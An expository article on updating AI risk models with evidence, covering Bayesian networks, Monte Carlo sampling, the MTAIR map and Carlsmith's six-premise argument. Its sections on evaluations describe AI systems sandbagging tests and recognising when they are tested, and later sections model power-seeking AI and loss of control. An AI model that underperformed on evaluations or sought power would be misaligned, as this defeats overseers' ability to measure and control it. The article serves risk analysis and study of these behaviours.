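# Updating AI risk models with new evidence: Bayesian networks and Monte Carlo simulations

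## What it means to update a risk model

Quantitative risk models of artificial intelligence (AI) are diagrams and simulations that assign probabilities to the ways advanced AI systems could cause serious harm. Engineers have long built such models for nuclear plants and aircraft, and since about 2016 researchers have tried to build them for AI, covering harms that range from phishing losses to human extinction. A model's output may be the yearly probability of a catastrophe, the expected damage, or a date by which AI reaches some level of ability. That output depends on what the modellers knew when they built the model. AI systems change within months, and test results and incident reports accumulate just as fast, so a model's usefulness depends a good deal on how its output responds to new evidence.

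*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) divides risk modeling into scenario building and risk estimation. Scenario building sets out a risk pathway, the chain of causal steps from a hazard (the source of the risk) to a harm. For example, an AI system can write working attack code, a criminal gains access to the system, the safeguards fail, the attack gets through, and a hospital loses its records. Risk estimation assigns a likelihood and a severity to those steps. Touzet and colleagues stress that a capability score is an input to a risk model, not its output. The harm from a skilled system also depends on who uses it, against whom, and how well the targets defend themselves.

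Most of these steps have little historical data, so their probabilities come largely from expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probability estimates from specialists. These estimates express degrees of belief. *A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks* (Heckerman, 1996) illustrates the idea with a sugar cube tossed repeatedly onto a wet surface. The cube changes shape a little with every toss, so there is no long run of identical trials, but one can still assign a probability to the outcome of the next toss. AI systems present much the same problem because each new one differs from the last.

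### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network represents a pathway, or several pathways that share steps, as a graph that a computer can use to calculate probabilities. Each node is an uncertain variable, such as whether an AI system has a certain capability. An arrow runs from a parent node to a child node when the child's probabilities depend on the parent's state, and modellers usually draw the arrows from causes to effects. Following the arrows must never lead back to the same node. Every node has a conditional probability table, which lists the probability of each of its states for every combination of its parents' states. A node without parents needs only one set of probabilities, its prior.

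Graph and tables together fix the joint distribution, that is, the probability of every possible combination of states. Heckerman gives the formula as a product with one factor for each node:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Missing arrows make a Bayesian network useful because they reduce the number of probabilities a modeller has to supply. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, and without a graph a modeller would have to supply 1,023 separate probabilities. If no node has more than two parents, 40 are enough. The probability of a single node is the sum of the joint probabilities over all the states of the other nodes. Wang, Neil and Fenton show this in *A Bayesian Network Approach for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment* for a node C with parents A and B. The joint distribution is P(A) × P(B) × P(C | A, B), where the vertical bar means "given", and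 summing it over A and B leaves P(C).

Once a network exists, new evidence can change its answer in four quite different ways, and people tend to call all of them "updating".

- Conditioning fixes a node at an observed value and recomputes the probabilities of the other nodes by Bayes' rule. The graph and the tables stay as they were.
- Parameter updating uses observed data to revise the numbers in the tables, such as the success rate of a test, while the graph stays fixed.
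- Re-elicitation means asking the experts for new numbers after new evidence, instead of computing the change within the model.
- Structural revision adds, removes or reconnects nodes because the evidence does not fit the existing graph.

### Conditioning on an evaluation

A simple example is a network with three yes-or-no nodes and invented probabilities. The first node is whether a new AI system has some dangerous capability, such as the ability to carry out a damaging cyber attack without expert help. The prior probability that it does is 0.2. An arrow runs from this node to the second, which is whether the developer's pre-release evaluation comes out positive. The probability of a positive result is 0.9 if the system has the capability (the detection rate) and 0.1 if it doesn't (the false-alarm rate). Another arrow runs from the first node to the third, which is whether serious harm occurs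 within a year. The probability of serious harm is 0.05 with the capability and 0.001 without it.

No arrow joins the evaluation to the harm. The graph thus contains an assumption: for someone who already knows whether the system has the capability, the test result adds nothing about harm. (A developer that tightened its safeguards after a positive result would break this assumption, and the graph would need another arrow.)

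Before any test, harm can come about with the capability or without it, and its probability is the sum:

0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0108, or about 0.011

Now the evaluation comes back positive. Bayes' rule states how far this should change the probability of the capability:

P(hypothesis | evidence) = P(hypothesis) × P(evidence | hypothesis) / P(evidence)

The middle term is the likelihood, the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and here it is 0.9. A positive result can come from a capable system (0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18) or from a false alarm (0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08), which makes 0.26 in all. Hence

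P(capability | positive) = 0.18 / 0.26 = 0.69

Replacing 0.2 with 0.69 in the same sum as before gives a probability of harm of 0.035. The risk has roughly tripled, although the numbers that link capability to harm have not changed. The probability that the system has the capability is lower than the 90 percent detection rate because four systems in five lack the capability, and some of those trigger false alarms.

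The same calculation is quicker in odds. The prior odds are 1 to 4. A positive result is nine times as likely with the capability as without it, so the new odds are 9 to 4, which is a probability of 0.69, as before. The evaluation affects the estimate only through this ratio of nine, so modellers who cannot estimate the ratio even roughly cannot compute how far a test result should shift the risk.

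The probability that a system has the capability and tests negative is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and the probability that it lacks the capability and tests negative is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A negative result therefore lowers the probability of the capability to 0.02 / 0.74, or 0.03, and the yearly probability of harm to 0.0023. Nearly all of this reassuring drop comes from the assumed detection rate. If the evaluation really catches only half of the capable systems, a negative result lowers the probability of the capability only to 0.10 / 0.82, or 0.12, and the yearly probability of harm is 0.0070, three times the modellers' estimate. The same mistake would affect a positive result much less, since it would still raise the probability of the capability to 0.56.

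One reason to expect tests to be overrated is that an AI system may sandbag, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than it could. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that evaluators may then underestimate the system's ability to cause harm. An experiment by Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, illustrates how hard it is to put a single number on detection. They told language models that an evaluation was under way and instructed them to behave with maximum caution. In some runs the instruction applied to every question, and in others only to one category of harm or only after a trigger phrase. Their detector looks for answer patterns that are improbable for a system of that overall ability, such as failing easy questions while passing hard ones. They set its threshold to flag 10 percent of the 171 models in their comparison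 group, and they call that false-alarm rate a policy choice.

The detector caught at least 80 percent of the selective cases. It can miss underperformance spread evenly over all questions, so the researchers use another test for that, which compares a system with its own earlier results. The right entry in the conditional probability table therefore depends on how the system holds back, which an evaluator does not know. The tested models were also following an instruction to underperform, and a system that hid its abilities without being told to might do so more skilfully.

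Evidence can also enter at the bottom of the graph. Suppose nobody ran an evaluation and a serious harm occurred within the year. The capability accounts for 0.010 of the 0.0108 probability of harm, so the probability that the system has the capability rises from 0.2 to 0.93. If the harm follows a negative evaluation, that probability rises from 0.03 to 0.58, so a single incident undoes most of the reassurance from the test. A year without serious harm changes the estimate much less, from 0.2 to 0.19. Even ten such years would lower it only to 0.13, because harm is unlikely in any one year whether or not the system is dangerous.

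| Evidence | Probability of the capability | Probability of harm in the coming year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.011 |
| Positive evaluation | 0.69 | 0.035 |
| Negative evaluation, detection rate 0.9 | 0.03 | 0.0023 |
| Negative evaluation, detection rate 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.0070 |
| A harm within the year, no evaluation | 0.93 | 0.046 |
| A harm within the year after a negative evaluation, detection rate 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.029 |

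The last two rows assume that the system stays the same from year to year and that one harm neither causes nor prevents another.

### Monte Carlo simulation and the direction of inference

Three nodes are easy to sum by hand, but calculation is harder in large networks where many nodes connect by more than one route. Heckerman notes that exact calculation in an arbitrary network of discrete variables is NP-hard, which means roughly that no known method stays fast for all networks as they grow, and that approximate calculation is NP-hard as well. Risk models also contain quantities such as money lost or attacks per year, which do not fit neatly into a table of states. In these cases, modellers often use Monte Carlo simulation. They draw many random values for the model's inputs, compute the output each time, and take the spread of the results as the distribution of the output.

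The literature on AI risk does not agree on when Monte Carlo simulation is appropriate. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, prefer Bayesian networks partly because simulations typically require historical data to define their input distributions. Touzet and colleagues recommend simulation when data are scarce, with experts supplying the distributions. Touzet and colleagues seem right, since experts can guess an input distribution as readily as they can guess the probability tables in a Bayesian network. A Bayesian network describes which variables depend on which, and Monte Carlo simulation is a method of computing, so the two are not really rivals. Wang and colleagues ran the same model of losses from cyber attacks both as a network and as a simulation, and the two produced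 nearly the same loss distribution.

The important difference for updating is whether evidence can change probabilities only from causes to effects or also from effects to causes. The simplest simulations use forward sampling, which works only from causes to effects. In the example, each run first draws whether the system has the capability, then draws whether harm occurs, with a probability that depends on the first result. Out of 100,000 runs, about 20,000 have the capability. Harm occurs in about 1,000 of these and about 80 of the others, which gives the same 0.0108 probability of harm as before.

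Now a real harm occurs, and the modeller sets the harm node to "yes" in every run. This does not change the probabilities of the nodes above it, because the computer has already drawn the capability with its old probability of 0.2 by the time it reaches the harm node. *Simulation Approaches to General Probabilistic Inference on Belief Networks* (Shachter and Peot 2013, originally 1989) states this formally: under forward sampling, the probability of drawing a given sample does not depend on the observed evidence. *Stochastic Simulation Techniques for Inference and Sensitivity Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2021) gives the general rule that evidence affects a sampled variable only if it is among that variable's ancestors in the graph.

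Forward simulation correctly handles evidence about a node's ancestors, which can make it look more responsive to evidence than it is. A modeller could reverse one arrow so that it runs from the evaluation to the capability, with a table that gives the capability a probability of 0.69 after a positive result and 0.03 after a negative one. Forward sampling would then respond correctly to evaluations. But filling in that table requires applying Bayes' rule beforehand with the prior of 0.2, so the table would be wrong as soon as the prior changed. Observing a harm would still not change the probability of the capability.

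The simplest remedy is to run the simulation forward and discard the runs that do not match what really happened. *Weighing and Integrating Evidence for Stochastic Simulation in Bayesian Networks* (Fung and Chang, 2013), another paper from 1989, describes this procedure, known as logic sampling. After a positive evaluation, about 26,000 of the 100,000 runs remain. Some 18,000 of them have the capability, so its estimated probability is again 0.69. After an observed harm, only 1,080 runs remain, 1,000 of them with the capability, which gives 0.93. Both estimates agree with the exact calculation. However, the second case discards almost 99 percent of the runs, and catastrophes would require discarding even more because they are much rarer than the harm in this example. Shachter and Peot add that the method's rate of convergence worsens exponentially with the number of separate pieces of evidence.

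Fung and Chang's alternative keeps every run. The computer draws only the unobserved nodes and weights each run by the likelihood of the evidence in that run. After a harm, a run with the capability has weight 0.05 and a run without it has weight 0.001. The total weights are 20,000 × 0.05 = 1,000 with the capability and 80,000 × 0.001 = 80 without it, so the probability of the capability is again 1,000 / 1,080, or about 0.93.

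Shachter and Peot compared discarding and weighting on a small medical network, in which the evidence was a patient with severe headaches but no coma. With 250 runs, the average error was 0.094 for discarding and 0.049 for weighting. Without any evidence, the methods did about equally well, as expected, with errors of 0.058 and 0.056. Weighting helps less when nearly all the likelihoods are close to 0 or 1, because most runs then get almost no weight. Fung and Chang concede that their method reduces to logic sampling in that case.

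Updating a Monte Carlo model does not require specialised software. Analytica, a program for building such models, gives every run equal weight by default, but users can change the weights to carry out Bayesian inference in an ordinary simulation. If observed outcomes never change a simulation's probabilities for their causes, nobody has set the weights. Because the weights are likelihoods, the modeller must first specify how probable the observed outcome would have been under each set of causes.

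### Revising the numbers

The detection rate was fixed at 0.9 in all of these calculations. Evaluators can revise it by running the test on AI systems they know have the capability, such as systems they have trained or instructed to hide it, and counting the hits and misses.

The standard method starts from a distribution over the unknown rate, here called θ. A convenient choice is the beta distribution, whose density is proportional to θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹ and whose mean is a / (a + b). Heckerman derives what happens when data arrive. The likelihood of s successes and f failures is θˢ(1 − θ)ᶠ, and multiplying it by the prior merely adds to the exponents:

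Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + s, b + f), with mean (a + s) / (a + b + s + f)

Suppose the evaluators begin with Beta(9, 1), which has mean 0.9. They try the test on ten systems with the capability, and it detects five and misses five. The new distribution is Beta(14, 6), and the estimated detection rate falls to 14 / 20, or 0.7. A negative result on the next system then leaves the capability at 0.08, where the old table gave 0.03. (Nuclear regulators revise event rates from incident counts in a similar way.)

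The sum a + b, which Heckerman calls an equivalent sample size, works like a number of earlier trials. The larger it is, the less new data changes the estimate. Evaluators who began with Beta(90, 10) would have had the same mean of 0.9, but the ten trials would have lowered it only to 0.86. Jackson and colleagues propose treating expert estimates this way, with a weight that reflects how confident each expert is. An overconfident panel can leave a model almost unresponsive to data for years, and a reader who sees only the mean of 0.9 cannot detect the problem.

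Modellers can place a distribution over a probability to represent their uncertainty about it (meta-uncertainty) or disagreement among experts. Sampling from this distribution does not update the model, though it is easy to mistake it for learning. For example, a simulation that draws a new detection rate from Beta(9, 1) in every run shows how unsure the modellers are about that rate, but the parameters 9 and 1 stay the same until someone counts hits and misses and updates them.

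The arithmetic is hard to apply to AI because it requires two conditions. First, the trials must be alike and independent. Touzet and colleagues give the example of phishing, where an attacker learns from the first hundred failures how to shape the next attempt, so a model that treats all attempts as equal underestimates the chance of an eventual breach. Second, someone must know the true state in each case. Outside the laboratory, an evaluator who sees a negative result does not know whether it was a miss. Heckerman shows that when a node or its parents go unobserved, the beta posterior becomes a mixture of distributions, and the number of components grows exponentially with the number of incomplete cases. Approximate methods exist, but they cannot recover the missing data.

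### Asking the experts again

Often there are no counts, and the evidence is a report of an incident or a new kind of AI system for which the model has no node. The obvious response is to ask the experts again, and they can consider things the model's tables left out. But this leaves no record of their reasoning. If a panel put the yearly harm from a capable system at 0.05 in spring and 0.08 in autumn, an outsider cannot tell how much of the change came from the new evidence, how much from a change in the panel's membership, and how much from the members' mood at the time.

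Re-eliciting experts' judgements after an incident makes this worse, because people tend to judge an event as more probable when examples come easily to mind. Touzet and colleagues warn that an expert may give too much weight to a recent, prominent failure. Formal protocols help somewhat, such as the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's reasons between rounds.

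Mixing re-elicitation with conditioning also risks counting the same evidence twice. Suppose the experts hear of the positive evaluation and raise their prior for the capability from 0.2 to 0.5. If the modeller then enters the same result into the network, the odds rise from 1:1 to 9:1, giving the capability a probability of 0.9 instead of the correct 0.69.

### Changing the graph

Sometimes the graph's structure is wrong. Suppose an AI system can recognise when it is being tested, and a capable system that does so triggers the evaluation with probability only 0.1. The graph now needs another node, "the system recognises tests", as a second parent of the evaluation result. If recognition has probability 0.5, the average detection rate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and a negative result leaves the probability of the capability at 0.12, as in the table above.

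So far, correcting the detection rate would have worked just as well as adding the new node. The node makes a difference when the developer runs a second evaluation of the same kind and it is also negative. In the original graph, with a detection rate of 0.9, two independent negatives lower the probability of the capability to 0.003. With a corrected rate of 0.5 but no new node, the probability is 0.07. With the new node it is 0.11, hardly less than after one test, because a system that recognized the first test as a test will probably recognize the second. No single detection rate in the old graph can reproduce this pattern.

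In principle, Bayes' rule can also choose between graphs. Heckerman assigns each candidate graph a prior probability and multiplies it by the probability of the data under that graph. If a system certainly has the capability, two negative results have probability 0.01 under the original graph and 0.41 under the graph with the extra node. Someone who gave that graph a prior probability of 0.1 should now give it 0.82.

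In practice, there are usually too many possible graphs to consider them all. Three variables allow 25 graphs and ten allow about 4 × 10¹⁸, so Heckerman describes methods for selecting one or a handful of good ones. Because data on AI catastrophes are sparse, even that selection depends largely on human judgement, and an automatic search can only recombine variables that somebody has thought of. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a network's structure and parameters both need regular review, which takes dedicated effort.

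### Five questions for any model

A claim that a risk model is "dynamic" or "updatable" could refer to any of these operations, or to one that nobody has carried out. Five questions help to clarify what the claim means.

1. Where does evidence enter? A benchmark score, or some other key risk indicator (a measurable quantity that serves as evidence about a factor in the model), may set an input at the top, as in cyber-risk networks driven by benchmark results. It may also fix a node further down, or merely prompt a new round of questions to experts.

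2. Do the modellers state a likelihood? In the worked example the whole effect of the evaluation came from the ratio of 0.9 to 0.1. Where no such figure exists, someone's judgement has decided how much a result counts, and another analyst cannot repeat the step.

3. Can observed harm change beliefs about causes? A network with a conditioning algorithm allows this, and so does a simulation that weights or rejects its runs. Plain forward sampling does not, however detailed the pathway.

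4. Can the structure change? The answer depends on whether the modellers have a procedure for noticing that evidence does not fit the graph, and on whether anyone has the task of redrawing it.

5. Has the output in fact changed after new evidence? A model may have all the machinery it needs while its published figures stay where they were on the day of release. To answer yes, one needs a figure from before, a figure from after, and the evidence that came between them.

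## The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, 2021 to 2022

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) was an early attempt to map the routes to AI catastrophe in a single graph. Its members wanted to show how the disputed questions about advanced AI depend on one another, and then to assign probabilities to them. They completed much of the mapping but little of the work on probabilities, so the project shows how far a risk model can respond to evidence before it has numbers.

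### Two predecessors

A fault tree starts from an unwanted outcome and works down through the combinations of events that could produce it, joining them with AND and OR gates. Engineers use such trees to study the safety of nuclear plants. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew one for an AI that improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence and can dominate the world. Six conditions must all hold for catastrophe:

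- Superintelligence by this route is possible.
- Someone builds the initial "seed" AI.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

Barrett and Baum were unsure how some of the gates should work. They listed four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into the seed AI, such as goals that stay the same while the AI rewrites itself. If any one measure is enough, safety fails only when all four fail, which is an AND gate. If all four are necessary, safety fails when any one of them does, which is an OR gate. They labelled the gate "AND/OR?" and suggested giving each version a probability. If each measure fails independently with probability 0.5, the probability that safety fails is 0.06 with the AND gate and 0.94 with the OR gate, so settling the structure could matter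 more than refining any of the inputs. Barrett and Baum used only true and false values and left probabilities to future work, though they hoped the tree would help identify precursor events to monitor.

In August 2019, Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published a diagram that maps arguments rather than accidents, according to *Rohin Shah Publishes "Clarifying Some Key Hypotheses in AI Alignment"* (2019), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Shah was a doctoral student. Its boxes contain disputed hypotheses, such as whether the first AI with general human-level ability will behave like a single goal-directed agent. Arrows marked yes, no or defer lead to other hypotheses and to the research strategies they favour. The diagram has no probabilities, and Cottier and Shah warned that its arrows stand for soft relations and flows of evidence, not logical implications.

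### The map and how to read it

MTAIR aimed to extend that diagram and turn it into a quantitative model. Daniel Eth of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, David Manheim, and Aryeh Englander of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory led the project, and Cottier joined the team. The laboratory paid for the first year. Starting in July 2021, the team presented a preliminary version in eight posts, listed in *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (Manheim, 2021).

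The map centres on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI): machines that can do, or quickly learn to do, almost all the economically relevant information-processing work that humans do. The map's main parts cover the period before HLMI, the transition to it, and the ways that transition could end badly.

| Part of the map | Question |
|---|---|
| Analogies and general priors | How hard is it to improve intelligence further, at and beyond the human level? |
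| Hardware progression | How much computing power could an HLMI project buy in a given year? |
| AI progression and requirements | When will HLMI arrive, and by which technical route? |
| Discontinuity and takeoff | Will abilities jump or accelerate, and how fast will the economy then grow? |
| Learned optimisation | Will training produce systems with objectives of their own? |
| Safety agendas | Which research programmes will make HLMI safe or correctable? |
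| Decisive strategic advantage | Could one project or coalition dominate the rest of the world? |
| Catastrophically misaligned HLMI (output) | Will a project with such an advantage cause an existential catastrophe? |
| Loss of control (output) | Will humanity lose control of its future without any one project taking over? |

The team drew the map in Analytica, the modelling program that can perform Bayesian inference using sample weights. Ovals and rounded boxes are variables. Boxes with bold outlines are modules, which open to show smaller diagrams, and small squares represent the logical operators AND, OR and NOT. A name in italics marks a copy of a node from another module. Blue nodes are hypotheses, green nodes are research agendas and red nodes are catastrophes. The graph has no cycles, although Analytica sometimes displays a two-way arrow between modules that share a copied node.

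When the team introduced the map in 2021, they cautioned that its arrows are not causal as such. An arrow from A to B means that information about A informs the estimate of B. For example, in Sammy Martin and Eth's *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* (2021), the expected date of HLMI informs the estimate of how many breakthroughs it still requires. The causation runs the other way, since fewer missing breakthroughs would bring the date forward.

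Backward arrows do no harm under conditioning, but they matter under forward sampling, where a new estimate of the date would change the expected number of breakthroughs, but settling the number of breakthroughs would not change the date through that arrow. The arrows also limit the map's use for predicting the effects of interventions, which matters because the team hoped to compare safety strategies with the model. A can be evidence for B even if changing A would not change B.

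### A path from agency to catastrophe

The team illustrated the map with a chain of disputes. Whether HLMI behaves as an agent affects whether it would try to modify itself or design successors. Whether it could succeed at either is disputed separately, and the answer partly determines how fast a takeoff could be, which affects the probability of catastrophe. The later posts cover most of this chain. *Modeling Failure Modes of High-Level Machine Intelligence* (Cottier, Eth and Martin, 2021) assigns the question of agency to a module on whether HLMI will be a "utility-maximising agent", roughly a system that always picks the action it scores highest, but that module was unfinished and the series does not cover it.

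The next step is self-improvement. Martin and Eth define an intelligence explosion as HLMI speeding up its own hardware or software progress until the rate of progress approaches vertical. Once HLMI exists, their software route has three conditions. Improvements in intelligence must not become steeply harder, there must be no ceiling just above the human level, and progress must depend mainly on existing intelligence instead of, say, physical experiments that nobody can speed up. (In a separate hardware route, HLMI designs better chips, which run more HLMI, which designs still better chips.)

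None of these conditions involves agency. HLMI can do AI research by definition, so people could start the same feedback loop by directing a system that has no goals of its own. The detailed model leaves out a link that the team's illustration includes, so someone who found strong evidence about agency would not know whether to change the estimate of takeoff speed.

An explosion would make economic growth roughly hyperbolic, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. Without an explosion, Martin and Eth assume a new, steady growth rate, estimated partly from the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Judging by those revolutions alone, the economy might double in days to weeks. They planned to represent the rate with a lognormal distribution because their uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude.

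Fast growth then raises the risk in two ways. It leaves people less time to notice and correct a misbehaving system. In the model, HLMI ends up misaligned if someone builds it, nobody can correct it along the way, and nobody has aligned it beforehand. Fast growth also widens the gap between the leading project and its rivals. Cottier, Eth and Martin include a simple case in which a project comes to account for more than half of the world economy only by outgrowing everyone else. A project that began at 0.1 percent would need about ten doublings if the rest of the world stood still. A ten-month lead would be enough if the project doubled every month, but it would need a ten-year lead if it doubled every year.

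The path ends in an AND gate. Catastrophe follows if the leading project gains a decisive strategic advantage and is misaligned, either because the HLMI is or because the people directing it are. The project must also choose to pursue its advantage, so agency matters again. Its operators may order this, or the HLMI may seek influence for itself. The estimate for influence-seeking depends partly on the unfinished module, so nobody could calculate the final output from the published diagrams alone, even with a probability for every other node. The map's other output, loss of control, does not require a dominant project. Cottier, Eth and Martin concede that their logic for it is more binary than they think justified.

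### Where a test result could enter

Suppose a developer tests whether an AI system can improve the training of its successor, and the gains stay steady over several rounds. This result is evidence about whether improvements become steeply harder. To use it, a modeller would add the test as a child of the node for that question and supply two likelihoods, the probability of seeing steady gains if improvements do become steeply harder and the probability if they do not.

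Suppose, using invented numbers, that the condition has a prior probability of 0.5, and that steady gains have probability 0.6 if it holds and 0.3 if it doesn't. Observing steady gains then raises the condition's probability to 0.67. If the other two conditions for the software route hold together with probability 0.4, independently of the first, the probability of an explosion rises from 0.20 to 0.27. If catastrophe has probability 0.2 after an explosion and 0.05 otherwise, its overall probability rises from 0.08 to 0.09. This change is small, even though steady gains are twice as likely if the condition holds, because an explosion needs two further conditions and catastrophe can also happen without one. The two posts provide none of the six probabilities this calculation requires.

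Martin and Eth discuss another part of the model that evidence could inform, a node for whether an AI with slightly less computing power than HLMI requires would be much less capable. If so, capability would jump suddenly as AI reached HLMI. Tests of how abilities grow with computing power bear directly on this, but the model instead assumes a set probability for each type of HLMI. Martin and Eth call this a "fixed likelihood", though it is not a likelihood in the sense of Bayes' rule. They acknowledge that the node probably needs much more internal detail.

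They also explain why adding that detail would be hard. In a deliberately cartoonish example, more computing power raises a language model's accuracy on a test from 99 to 99.9 percent, exactly on trend. The better model can plan over a year instead of a day and could run a company, while the weaker one can do little more than write news articles. An evaluator who measures economic usefulness would record a large jump, but one who measures accuracy would record none. The modellers therefore need to define the node precisely before they can estimate a likelihood.

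Benchmark scores can more directly affect the estimate of when HLMI will arrive. The team planned to combine five estimates of the computing power that current methods would need to reach HLMI, one of which extrapolates performance on existing benchmarks. A new score could change that extrapolation, but its effect on the date would depend on the weight given to that estimate, and so largely on whether human-level scores on current benchmarks would really amount to HLMI.

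### How much the team quantified

In July 2021 the team described quantification as still largely in the planning phase. The software could already accept a user's own numbers and recalculate, but the project lacked estimates that anyone had reason to trust. Manheim addresses this problem in the eighth and last post, *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*. He argues that asking experts when HLMI will arrive is of little use if they understand the term differently or reject the concept.

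The team therefore began with pile sorting, a method from anthropology. An expert sorts cards labelled with AI safety terms into groups, explains the grouping aloud, and adds cards for anything that seems to be missing. The team had tried their methods on one another but not yet on outside experts, and the only way they had found to summarise the results was through long qualitative discussion. The sorting was meant to show how experts think about the subject, so even a successful round would not have produced probabilities.

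Manheim also planned to include what he calls meta-uncertainties, such as the unreliability of long-term forecasts and the chance that the model's structure is wrong. (He uses the term for more than a probability distribution over an estimate.) These factors would reduce confidence in the model's conclusions. Including them is sensible, but a general discount for unreliability does not show what a particular test result means.

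The summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project*, appeared in June 2022. Its abstract describes an initial software implementation that "can incorporate probability estimates", but gives no probability of catastrophe. Analytica's *Could humans lose control over advanced AI?*, an undated case study by the software's vendor, describes a second phase under way, in which Englander and two of the vendor's executives are trying to quantify some of the forecasts, risks and interventions. The project produced a numerical model in 2023, but built it around Joseph Carlsmith's argument for existential risk rather than the whole map.

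The map seems not to have changed since 2022. Manheim's index ends with the post on elicitation, and the summary report does not appear to have been revised. The team's example of a leading AI system was GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

### What a map without probabilities can do

The best argument for the map is that it shows where people disagree. Eth's *Paths To High-Level Machine Intelligence*, the third post in the series, is partly for readers who do not understand why knowledgeable people differ so much about AI. Martin and Eth illustrate these differences by placing four positions on the same nodes: those of the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, the economist Robin Hanson, and an unnamed sceptic.

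| Node | Yudkowsky | Christiano | Hanson | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Sudden jump around HLMI | Yes | No | No | No |
| Economic growth after HLMI | Hyperbolic, with no significant intermediate doublings | Hyperbolic, with intermediate doublings of about a year | Doubles in weeks to months | Doubles in years or longer |
| HLMI spread across many systems | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

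The table shows whose position a given finding would weaken. Evidence that abilities rise smoothly until HLMI would count against Yudkowsky's position, but would not help settle the dispute between Christiano and Hanson, since neither expects a jump. Evidence that AI research becomes steeply harder would count against both Yudkowsky and Christiano. We could not see these differences if each of them gave only a single probability of catastrophe. Manheim allows that the conceptual model may prove more valuable than any quantitative estimates.

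However, such a map is hard to act on. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) says that conceptual analyses of catastrophic AI risk in general are difficult to use directly for setting risk thresholds, ranking mitigations or weighing policy options. They are also hard to update, because sometimes the map cannot show whether a finding should raise or lower the total risk. Suppose researchers learn that AI systems can easily trade improvements with one another. In the model, this makes HLMI more likely to be spread among many projects, so a single project is less likely to dominate the world. But the loss-of-control scenarios become more likely, because they require that nobody gains such dominance. The model would need numerical estimates to show which effect is larger.

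### The five questions

The MTAIR team identified several of the many points where evidence could enter its map. It did not publish a likelihood for any test result, so each reader has to decide how much a result should count.

The team planned to calculate the outcomes by Monte Carlo simulation from experts' estimates, so observing harm would not change beliefs about its causes. Analytica would let them weight the runs by the evidence, but they did not describe doing so. The choice of outcomes makes updating harder still. The red nodes represent points of no return, after which existential catastrophe is very likely, and nobody could count on being able to revise a model after observing one. The useful evidence would come from smaller incidents, such as an AI system briefly escaping its operators' control. Cottier, Eth and Martin acknowledge that they ignore recovery from a temporary loss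 of control, so a modeller would first have to add nodes for such incidents.

Researchers can change the model's structure by hand. The team invited readers to point out missing disagreements, and Manheim describes how researchers might add an arrow after an interview if an expert, asked about hardware progress, said that it depends on economic growth. But this is slow work. AMTAIR, a later attempt to build such networks automatically from texts, credits the team in its *Preface* with showing that formal modelling of these arguments was possible, "even if arduously manual". Nobody seems to have kept the full map up to date after 2022.

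The team never published a probability of catastrophe from the full map, so there is no earlier figure for judging whether new evidence has changed the map's output.

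## Numerical models of Carlsmith's argument for existential risk

Numerical estimates of existential risk came from a narrower argument than MTAIR's map, made by Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He broke one route to catastrophe into six premises and gave each a probability. Others have since used his premises in simulations, and some of their results differ by a factor of ten, mostly because the simulations treat uncertainty differently.

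### Six premises and their product

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) considers AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or persuasion; they make and carry out plans; and they understand what they could do with power over people. Carlsmith calls these APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). He worries that a system with faulty objectives would try to gain power because power helps with almost any objective.

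The premises concern what happens by 2070, and each probability is conditional on all the earlier premises being true. The last two columns come from multiplying his figures.

| Premise | Probability | Running product | Probability of catastrophe once this premise and all earlier ones are known to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
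| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 9.9% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 25% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause, say, over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 38% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 95% |
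| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 100% |

The product of the six premises' probabilities is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, which Carlsmith rounds to 5 percent. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that do not fit the premises, for example if someone builds APS systems out of curiosity when the incentives are weak. Low and high estimates for the premises give a range of about 1 to 40 percent. His central estimate also varies between 1 and 10 percent, depending on his mood and what he has been thinking about.

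Carlsmith's argument is already a small Bayesian network, a chain in which each premise can hold only if the one before it does. The last column of the table shows how conditioning would work. If misaligned AI systems caused a trillion dollars of damage, premises 1 to 4 would all be true and the probability of catastrophe would rise to 38 percent. But most evidence doesn't establish that a premise is true, and the chain has no nodes for weaker evidence such as test results or smaller incidents.

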